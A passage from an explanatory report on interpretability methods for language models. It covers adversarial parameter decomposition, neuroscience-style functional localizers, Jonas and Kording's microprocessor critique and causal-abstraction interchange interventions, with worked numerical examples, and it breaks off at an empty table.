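Nobody can check every combination, and random sampling misses the bad ones. Suppose 100 components that seem unneeded each have a small effect on the output. Half add 0.1 and half subtract 0.1, so together they add up to zero. If we multiply each by a random number between 0 and 1, the total is typically only about 0.3 away from zero. But if we keep the ones that add and remove the ones that subtract, the total is 5.

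Bushnaq and colleagues found that this was a serious weakness of the stochastic method. In a language model, they found masks that made its decomposition perform worse than random guessing. Their third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore trains with random masks, as before, and with masks chosen by an optimiser. The optimiser adjusts these masks step by step to make the output as wrong as possible, within the limits that the importances set.

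This search can also be too severe. A network in superposition may hold many small circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise to the output. Normally the noise mostly cancels, as in the example with 100 components, so we would like to count those circuits as unneeded. But an optimiser that can choose a new combination for each input will find the one in which the noise adds up. In their evaluations, the researchers therefore make it use the same combination for every text in a batch. They are less interested in combinations that exploit the noise in a single text than in those that harm the output on many texts, which point to a fault in the decomposition.

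They don't know how resistant to such searches a decomposition needs to be. They suggest considering which removals someone would actually want to make. A person who deletes a model's knowledge of biology needs the rest of the model to keep working, and is unlikely to hit by accident on the one combination that ruins some unrelated sentence.

### What the researcher still sets

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms. The weights below are those Bushnaq and colleagues used for their language model. The terms are on different scales, so a larger weight doesn't mean the term is more important.

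| Term | What it keeps low | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Error under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Error under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | The causal importances | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | How often any one piece is important | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The difference between the weights and the sum of the pieces | 10,000,000 |

The rank-one pieces may not add up exactly to the original matrix, so VPD treats the remainder term as an extra piece whose importance is always 0. The network therefore has to work with any fraction of the remainder removed.

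The frequency term is new in VPD and concerns simplicity. A single rank-one piece can serve two unrelated purposes, and the researchers saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece had one function when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a piece doesn't reduce the importance term. If the piece is fully important at eight positions in a batch of text, four for each purpose, the total importance is eight before and after the split. The frequency term does fall, because its value for a piece that is fully important at *s* positions is *s* log₂(1 + *s*). It is 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4 for the undivided piece and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 = 18.6 for the two halves together.

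The researchers have an argument from information theory for this formula, roughly that we must specify a frequently used piece more precisely to keep the total error low. But they say they arrived at it largely by trial and error, and they aren't confident that it or the other terms are the best choices. They also have no principled measure of how simple a piece of a network is. The method shortens the list of weights in use on an input, but we want to understand the computation those weights perform, which may not be simple even when the list is short.

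The importance weight is one of the settings that need the most tuning. A value that is too high makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct the output poorly, while one that is too low leaves too many pieces important at once. Between those extremes, the researcher chooses how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description, as with an SAE's sparsity penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues would like a future version to predict a cut-off for each piece on each input, so that one decomposition could provide both a short, rough account and a long, accurate one.

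Different data could also give different units for the same weights, because importance is defined on particular inputs. Weights that a model uses only for Latin will look removable if the text used for the decomposition contains no Latin. The researchers suggest decomposing a model for one narrow set of texts, which should take much less compute and return only the pieces relevant to those texts.

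### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the Pile, a large collection of text and code, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the matrices that convert text to activations and back, which hold more than half of the model's 67 million parameters.

They started with 38,912 subcomponents and counted one as alive if its average importance was above one in a million. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive. At a typical position in a text, 205 subcomponents, or about 2% of those alive, had an importance above zero. The live subcomponents were spread unevenly across layers, with 3,709 in the first and 848 in the second.

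The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents to see whether these numbers merely reflect how many were available. Here they counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens, which gives lower totals. Every run had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, and neither sparsity nor accuracy changed much. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of live latents rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. This contrast is the best evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting. It means that the method determines the number of parts instead of the user setting it, though the researchers kept the weights of the loss terms fixed throughout.

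A second test is less convincing. The researchers compared small and large decompositions and found that 57% of the pieces in the small one had more than one close match in the large one for a transcoder, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's low figure may include many pieces with no close match at all, since its pieces often match poorly from one run to the next.

To measure this, the researchers trained five decompositions that differed only in their random seed. They matched each vector in one run to the most similar vector in another and averaged the cosine similarities.

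| What they compared | Average best similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained to match each layer's output | 0.61 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
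| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers, while one in a per-layer transcoder contributes to the output of only one. The last figure is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. It is still far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. When VPD and transcoders both train on the final output, VPD's results agree slightly better across seeds. Transcoders trained in the usual way agree much better than either. So VPD reliably finds about the same number of pieces in this model, but which pieces it finds varies with the seed. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a range of decompositions may be equally faithful, and they give faithfulness more weight than agreement between seeds.

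### How closely the pieces reproduce the model

The original model has an average error of 2.71 in predicting the next token. With every subcomponent but without the remainder, the error is 2.72. The subcomponents are trained to add up to the weights, so this result is only weak evidence that the division is good. The error is 2.84 with random masks and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important subcomponents, depending on the cut-off for importance.

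These increases look small, but a model improves slowly late in training, so a small difference in error can represent a lot of training. The researchers therefore also report how far through its original training the model was when it had the same error. This was 27% for random masks and 8% to 12% for the important pieces alone, which form the short description of what the model does on each input. They know of only one comparable published figure, 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by an SAE with 16 million latents. VPD replaced every layer, but of a far smaller model, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training about equally efficiently.

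Adversarial masks do much more damage, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge.

| Steps in the search for bad masks | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 vocabulary items the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces makes the model far worse than blind guessing. Complete resistance may be neither possible nor desirable, for the reasons above, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could get much closer to it. This decomposition fails their third requirement, taken literally, because it holds up against a brief search for counterexamples but not a long one.

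### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD increased the prediction error less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units, whether counted per matrix or per MLP, and for the same total number of parameters in use.

Part of this advantage comes from the training objective. VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output as well, the best of them raised the error by about 0.2, compared with 0.42 for VPD in the same test.

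A different weakness of these transcoders was that they did badly under conditions they weren't trained for. In one version of the test, each transcoder receives the activations that the original model would have produced. In another, it receives activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. Per-layer transcoders trained under the first condition raised the error by as little as 0.18 under that condition, but by 2.9 to 3.5 under the second. Those trained under the second condition did badly under the first, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which lowers the error without reproducing what each MLP does. VPD raised the error by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions, and also when only one MLP was replaced at a time.

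This is a good reason to trust VPD's pieces more as parts of the original computation, but not to expect lower error from them. VPD's subcomponents also scored about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders on interpretability, which was tested by having a language model pick out the one text in a set that did not activate a given unit. The researchers ignored importances below 0.1 in this comparison, and VPD scored much lower without that cut-off.

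### Attention patterns shared between heads

Attention heads were awkward units because a head may perform several functions, some of which may also involve other heads. Each subcomponent of an attention matrix can span all the heads in its layer, so it can capture a computation spread across them.

To decide where to look, a head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position it could attend to. The better a key fits the query, the more attention that position gets. VPD splits the query matrix and the key matrix into rank-one pieces, so the score of any two positions becomes a sum over pairs of pieces. For activations *x* at the current position and *y* at the other, and leaving aside an adjustment for distance, each pair contributes

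(*v*_query · *x*) × (*u*_query · *u*_key) × (*v*_key · *y*)

The outer factors measure how strongly the two positions activate the pieces. The middle factor measures how well the pieces fit each other and can differ between heads.

In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece are important at nearly every position. In several heads, their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query piece in the layer had no noticeable effect. These results show that attention to the preceding token is spread across several heads, although researchers usually attribute it to a "previous token head" and this layer has one that fits the description.

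The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which is important at 16% of positions. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, with different heads covering different distances. Other computations involve fewer heads. For example, a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with one key piece for "it" and another mostly for "there", almost entirely within two heads. This mechanism is crude, since it can link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

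The researchers chose these case studies by hand from one layer of one small model. The ablation is much stronger evidence than the fact that subcomponents have weights in every head. That fact is only weak evidence by itself, because nothing in the method confines a subcomponent to one head.

### An edit by hand

Someone who has found the right piece of the weights should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and mostly inactive on the same character elsewhere. They kept the read direction of one subcomponent, so that it would respond to the same contexts, and replaced its write direction with one that makes the model predict the letter "o". This turned emoticons into the surprised face ":o".

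The edit raised the probability of "o" in the right places. For comparison, the researchers used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small low-rank additions to a matrix, to produce the same change by modifying the same matrix. After training on 947 examples, LoRA changed the model's other predictions less than the manual edit did for the same effect. With ten examples, it changed predictions around the emoticon less than the manual edit did, but changed those in the rest of the text more.

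The edit worked without any training but was not the most precise way to get the result. The researchers say they picked this case because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit shows that at least one subcomponent does what its description suggests, but not how many others would.

### Merging the pieces

Subcomponents belong to single matrices, whereas the weights that store a fact about the sky may lie in several. To get from one to the other, we have to decide which subcomponents form a component together. In the toy networks this was obvious. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues choose the grouping with the shortest description, using this cost:

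cost = *s*₁(log₂ *k* + *α* *r*₁) + *s*₂(log₂ *k* + *α* *r*₂) + … + *s*_k(log₂ *k* + *α* *r*_k)

Here *k* is the number of groups, *s* is the number of positions at which a group is important, and *r* is the number of subcomponents in it. A group is important whenever any of its subcomponents is. The term log₂ *k* is the number of bits needed to specify which group is active. The other term accounts for the machinery we have to inspect when the group is active, and *α* sets the weight of that term.

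Suppose there are *k* = 10,000 groups, so log₂ *k* ≈ 13.3. Two subcomponents are each important at 100 positions, 80 of them shared. If they are kept separate, they are named 200 times in total, with one piece to inspect each time. If they are merged, the group is named 120 times, with two pieces to inspect each time.

| | *α* = 10 | *α* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 200 × (13.3 + 10) = 4,660 | 200 × (13.3 + 30) = 8,660 |
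| Merged | 120 × (13.3 + 20) = 3,996 | 120 × (13.3 + 60) = 8,796 |
| Cheaper | Merged | Separate |

In general, for two equally common pieces, let *q* be the share of one piece's positions at which the other is important too. If *k* is large, merging is cheaper when

*α* < *q* / (1 − *q*) × (log₂ *k*) / 2

With 10,000 groups, pieces that occur together half the time merge if *α* is below 6.6, and pieces that occur together 80% of the time merge if it is below 26.6. The choice of *α* therefore determines how often two pieces must occur together before we call them one part.

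The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It usually picks one of the mergers that give the lowest value of the objective it is minimizing, with some randomness so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor early choice. It continues until a single group is left, then goes back to the point at which further merging stopped lowering the objective.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not try many values of *α*, and they seldom used the merged components because the subcomponents were usually interpretable already. Some groups did make sense, such as one in the bracket circuit that joined second- and third-layer subcomponents that all respond to opening angle brackets. But the algorithm groups subcomponents based only on whether they are important at the same position. A query subcomponent at the current word and a key subcomponent at an earlier word may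 always work together but never be important at the same position, in which case the algorithm has no basis for merging them.

Merging components also affects which ones count as important. On the input where component A adds 5 and component B subtracts 5, both are important if we can remove them separately. If we treat them as one component, its contribution is zero, and we can remove any fraction of it without changing the output. VPD determines importance before merging, so it may count some components as important only because it hasn't merged them yet. The researchers don't know how often this happens, but they suggest that later methods could learn the components and their groups at the same time.

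## Starting from cognitive domains and tasks

The methods so far divide a network by some measured quantity, and researchers work out afterwards what the parts do. Neuroscientists often start from the function instead. To find brain regions that process language, they scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then look for regions that are more active for the sentences. They call this a functional localizer. Both kinds of reading require vision and attention, so the comparison should cancel those out and leave what is specific to language.

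Such experiments support several proposed networks in the human brain. The language network is active when people read or hear language, but not when they do arithmetic. The multiple demand network becomes more active as a task gets harder, and is involved in mathematics, logic and reading computer code. The theory of mind network is active when people reason about what others believe or feel. These proposals give researchers ready-made categories to look for in a language model, though some neuroscientists dispute the evidence for a separate language network.

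### The language localizer

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran language models on 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve made-up words. They recorded the activations at the output of every layer, which for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. These units are slots in the residual stream, so the architecture gives them no special status. For each unit they computed a t-value, which compares the difference between two averages with the amount of variation:

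*t* = (average on sentences − average on non-words) / √(variance on sentences/240 + variance on non-words/240)

A unit that averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a variance of 1 on both, has *t* = 2.2. The 1% of units with the highest *t* values counted as the model's language network.

Ablating these units destroyed the models' ability to write. Before ablation, all the models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterwards, one produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Across ten models, ablating as few as 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

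The same procedure gave mixed results for reasoning and social inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a multiple demand network by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for a theory of mind network by contrasting ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. They found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for social inference in only four.

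A follow-up by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, was more discouraging. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, and compared ablating the most active 1% of units with ablating random units and the least active units. Ablating the most active units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six benchmarks, and on one mathematics benchmark ablating the least active units did the most damage. Ablating units selected by the arithmetic contrast harmed social reasoning more than ablating units selected by the social contrast. The contrasts were narrow (the arithmetic one used only addition and subtraction), so better ones might work. But a localizer selects units by what activates them, which Lange and colleagues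 found to be a poor guide to their effects.

The language result has also drawn criticism. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out that a few units in language models have activations up to twenty times as large as others in the same layer, and that even storing these imprecisely can ruin a model. They suspect that the localizer finds such outliers, and that setting them to zero damages the model whether or not they are related to language. The t-value partly guards against this, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by twenty leaves *t* unchanged. But ablating an outlier that does get a high *t* could do far more harm than ablating a typical random unit, so random units are not a fair control.

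### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) kept the categories from neuroscience but selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They assigned each of 46 tasks to the domain of the brain network that should support it, although many of these tasks have not been tested in the brain.

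Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ just enough to change the answer:

- Language (8 tasks): "The actresses" needs "stand", while "The actress" needs "stands".
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks): 132 − 129 gives 3, while 130 − 129 gives 1.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks): charcoal absorbs the light of a flashlight, while a shiny knife reflects it.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks): Ali feels joyful after winning a competition and sad after losing it.

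The researchers used only pairs where the model got both versions right, and only tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

They then scored the neurons with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. It estimates the effect of every neuron at once instead of patching them one by one:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × (rate at which the preference for the original's answer rises with that activation)

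We can try this on the toy network from the start of this report. The original input is 1, 1, whose answer is 0, and the alternative is 1, 0, whose answer is 1. We measure the preference for the original's answer as 1 minus the output. Neuron A's activation is 2 on the original and 1 on the alternative, and each unit of activation lowers the preference by 1, so its score is (2 − 1) × (−1) = −1. Neuron B scores (1 − 0) × 2 = 2. The scores add up to 1, exactly the difference in preference between the two inputs. In a real model the result is only approximate, because the later layers are not linear.

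For each task, Han and colleagues summed the scores over all pairs at the last position of the prompt. They kept the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of the model's neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

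For two lists of 2,000 neurons, these percentages mean about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 across domains. Two random lists from a model with two million neurons would share about two. Tasks in different domains therefore share many more top neurons than expected by chance. Even within a domain, though, two tasks typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons.

To check the estimates, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activations while the model did another. Each neuron's new activation was its value on the alternative version of the second task's problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they didn't.

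| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates these averages because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. Weighting the four domains equally reduces the within-domain loss from 25.9 points to 19.1. The social result is the weakest. Han and colleagues write in the main text that the difference holds in every domain, but according to their supplement it is not statistically significant for social reasoning (*p* = 0.074 when they ablated social neurons and tested other domains, 0.146 when they ablated other domains'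 neurons and tested social reasoning). The overall pattern appears in each of the six models.

Finally, they clustered the tasks by overlap, asked for four groups, and compared these with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index. This index counts the pairs of tasks that two groupings both put together and corrects for chance:

index = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (average number together in one grouping − number expected by chance)

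Suppose six tasks form two domains of three, and a clustering puts one task in the wrong group. The domains put 6 of the 15 pairs together, the clustering puts 7 together, and 4 pairs are in both sets. We would expect 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 shared pairs by chance, so the index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Han and colleagues obtained 0.78, so the four groups matched the four domains well but not perfectly.

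### How much the choice of tasks explains

It is less surprising that clustering recovers the four domains when every task comes from one of them and the method has to return four groups. Suppose tasks lie along a line, and the overlap between two tasks depends only on the distance between them. The tasks then have no natural groups, but a researcher who tests only those at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 will find two clearly separated groups because the sample omits the tasks between 2 and 10.

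Some tasks combine two domains. A word problem about dividing money fairly is both formal and social, and a program that simulates a falling ball is both formal and physical. If such tasks overlapped about equally with both domains, the domains would look like regions of a continuum. A freer choice of tasks would also include abilities outside the four domains, such as recalling facts or translating, and would let the data determine the number of groups. Varying the reasoning and the subject separately would also be useful, for example by posing the same deduction about numbers, objects and people. If the overlap depended on the subject, the groups would be topics rather than kinds of reasoning.

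Selecting tasks this way does not guarantee overlap within a domain, since tasks that neuroscientists group together could still use unrelated neurons. But some tasks within a domain hardly differ. Five of the eight language tasks test grammatical agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that different kinds of agreement rely on the same units in a language model. The overlap among these tasks may therefore reflect a module for agreement rather than for language. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template with two worked examples.

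Overlap between tasks that look different is better evidence. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic and computer code share substantially more neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning do. Three of the social tasks also use two worked examples, so comparing them with the physical tasks would help separate the effect of the template from that of the domain.

The researchers tested whether tasks in a domain group together just because they use similar words. They repeated the clustering with four measures of how similar the prompts are in vocabulary or meaning. The measure based on a separate model's summaries of whole sentences did best, with an index of 0.39, while the Qwen model's own input vectors for the words reached only 0.04. Being in the same domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for each measure, though much less strongly when they accounted for the sentence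 summaries (a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the others). Word meaning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. None of these measures isolates the format of the prompt or the kind of answer it calls for.

A second control used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). It got both versions right in 77% of language pairs but in only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs. It did worse than guessing in those three domains because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. In GPT-2, overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. The tasks and the method therefore don't produce the four domains in every model.

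That rules out a simple artefact, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes the pattern in larger models. If GPT-2 processes two versions of a problem almost identically, attribution patching has little to measure. In large models that process them differently, the tasks might group by reasoning, topic or type of answer. A more informative control would give a large model the same texts with questions that need no reasoning.

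The researchers also varied how many neurons they selected. The ablation figures below are for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the domains weighted equally.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
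| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains is statistically significant at every level, but the overlap ratio falls from 5.4 to 1.4. Larger lists overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues note, but two random sets of 5% of all neurons would overlap by only about 3%, so much of the 10.2% is probably real sharing. The domains look like separate modules if we consider only the highest-scoring neurons, but they appear to overlap heavily if we include more.

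All of this takes neurons as the basic unit. In the toy network, the method would select neuron B and discard neuron A because A's score is negative, even though the two only work as a pair. The overlap also doesn't show that neurons are the right units, because if two tasks use the same direction in activation space, the same neurons will get high scores in both, even if that direction is spread over many neurons. Testing whether the domains depend on this choice would require repeating the analysis on the same tasks with latents or pieces of the weights as the units.

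### Formal and functional language tasks

A different unit gave a different result for language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story). It defines formal competence by what the human language network does. If language models are organised in the same way, formal tasks should share parts of the model with one another but not with functional tasks.

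Hanna and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five tasks of each kind. The formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and forming the plurals of made-up words. The functional ones included naming capital cities and tracking which object is in which box. For each task they looked for a circuit made of edges, which are connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. They ranked the edges by estimated effect and found the smallest number of top edges that gave a faithfulness of at least 85%:

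faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

The corrupted score comes from running the model on an altered input, such as "The key on the cabinet" instead of "The keys on the cabinet". To score the circuit, the researchers run it on the original input while every edge outside it carries activations from the altered one. Suppose the right verb scores 0.8 above the wrong one in the full model, 0.7 below it in the corrupted run, and 0.6 above it in the circuit. The faithfulness is (0.6 + 0.7)/(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.87, so the circuit passes. This tests whether the selected parts are sufficient, whereas ablating them tests whether they are necessary.

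The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Clustering the tasks by overlap did not recover the two categories. Differences in size limit how much two circuits can overlap. The agreement circuit contains 0.71% of a model's edges on average and the largest circuit contains 3.00%, so their overlap would be only 0.24 even if the larger contained all of the smaller. But this limit applies within categories as well as between them, so it doesn't obviously explain why overlap is so similar in the two cases.

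Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks did better on functional tasks. So the distinction appears in how well circuits perform across tasks, but not in which edges they share. Perhaps a few shared edges account for most of a circuit's performance, or different edges perform similar computations.

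The contrast with Han and colleagues is partly due to granularity. Hanna and colleagues treat each MLP as a single node, so their circuits can't show whether two tasks use different neurons in the same MLP. Hanna and colleagues also used smaller models, and their functional category combines abilities that Han and colleagues keep apart. The variety of their formal tasks may matter too. Han and colleagues used two of these tasks, but six of their eight language tasks came from one benchmark and mostly tested agreement.

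### Necessary for a task but not a module for it

Even a clean ablation result can be misleading about what a part does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip whose workings engineers know completely. In a simulation, Jonas and Kording removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games.

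Jonas and Kording explain that no transistor is specialised for a game, though someone who saw only these results might conclude that some are specialised for Donkey Kong. Transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, and removing a transistor stops a game if the game needs that transistor's circuit. Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting up. Of the three, only Donkey Kong would then stop if part of the subtraction circuit were removed, but so would any fourth game that subtracts. Jonas and Kording suggest that such experiments would be more meaningful with a program that isolates one function, such as one that repeats the same arithmetic operation.

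Han and colleagues partly address this problem in two ways. First, they selected neurons on one task and measured the damage on others, which is like trying the fourth game. For formal reasoning, the average loss of 32 points on other tasks makes it unlikely that most of the selected neurons serve only one task. Second, they used minimal pairs, which come closer than whole games to isolating a function because nearly everything else about the problem stays the same.

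However, the fourth task is often similar to an earlier one, such as three-number addition after two-number addition. The neurons may also perform an operation that is common in one domain's tasks but not specific to that domain. For example, about half of the formal tasks have answers in digits, so some "formal reasoning" neurons might help to write numbers. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words use the same neurons, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. They have no comparable check for the physical tasks, most of which end in a choice between two labels such as "floats" and "sinks".

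Comparing minimal pairs also misses components that all tasks share. If a neuron's activation is 3 on both versions of a problem, its score is (3 − 3) × rate = 0, however much the model relies on it. The same method would miss many of the 1,560 transistors that every game requires. Han and colleagues' claim that the domains use largely distinct neurons therefore applies only to neurons that track the difference between two problems, not to everything the model uses to solve them.

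This may explain an apparent conflict over language. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that ablating their language units leaves a model unable to do any task posed in words, while ablating the language neurons that Han and colleagues identified lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. Han's neurons help the model choose between words such as "stand" and "stands" at the end of a prompt, and it may not need them to read a question about flashlights.

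The selected neurons are also less necessary than they appear from the headline figures. Those figures come from replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative problem, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero, the losses within each domain were much smaller: 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal, 3.7 for physical and 1.5 for social reasoning. The neurons were still selective, since the losses in other domains were only 0.6 or 0.7 points, but the model could do most of the tasks without them. Backup neurons might compensate, or the other 99.9% of neurons might do most of the computation.

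Knowing where a task's neurons are also doesn't explain how they produce the answer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) distinguish these questions using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, which separates what a system computes, the steps it takes and the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register, for instance, computes sums. It might do this by adding digit by digit and carrying, with either gears or silicon. Han and colleagues identify parts and the tasks they affect, but not the steps in between. To test for those steps, researchers need to propose an algorithm and look for its intermediate results inside the network.

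## Starting from a proposed algorithm

Suppose a network takes in three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs their sum. It might add the first two, keep the result and then add the third. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this example to introduce causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network runs a proposed algorithm. It has three stages:

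1. Write the algorithm as a set of named variables, each computed from earlier ones. Here *S* = *x* + *y*, and the output is *S* + *z*.
2. Propose an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network. For example, a certain group of neurons might hold *S*.
3. Change that part and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The change in the third stage is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching combined with a prediction of the output. It copies activations from a run on the source input into a run on the base input. The network normally outputs 6 for the base (1, 2, 3), and *S* is 9 for the source (4, 5, 6). If the chosen neurons hold *S*, patching them makes the network add 9 and 3, so the output should change from 6 to 12.

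One successful swap proves little here because every number in this source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping in the sum of any two numbers raises the answer by 6. Using (2, 4, 7) as the source instead distinguishes the candidates.

| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 9 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 11 |
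| *y* + *z* | 12 | 12 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 13 |
| *x* only | 9 | 7 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts / all swaps tested

If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9 and the neurons hold *x* + *z*, a test for *x* + *y* gives an IIA of only 6.7%, even though the network adds correctly every time. The network's output matches the algorithm's prediction only when *y* and *z* change by the same amount between the base and the source. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests for each of the three possible intermediate sums in every layer of GPT-2 small, because a single algorithm may describe the model only partly.

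Unlike a probe, the swap also tests whether the network uses the information in the neurons. The source's *z* should make no difference, even if a probe can predict *z* from those neurons, so the source (4, 5, 9) should also give 12.

An alignment can match several neurons with one variable. In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues show that we can build any alignment from three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and merging the values of a group. For example, in the toy network that compares two bits, neurons A and B hold (0, 0) if neither bit is 1, (1, 0) if one is, and (2, 1) if both are. We can ignore the copy of the bit in the first slot, merge A and B, and treat (0, 0) and (2, 1) as the same value, since both give the answer 0. This leaves a single variable, "exactly one bit is 1". Ignoring parts gives a subset and merging them gives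 a quotient, so one explanation can use both.

### Learning the directions that carry a variable

Early work looked for each variable in a separate group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail even in a tiny network. The network takes two bits and answers "yes" if both are 1. It has two neurons, whose activations are the two bits rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "yes" if the activations add up to more than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each bit as a variable and then combines them.

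If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping the first variable should change the answer to "yes", but swapping the first neuron doesn't.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
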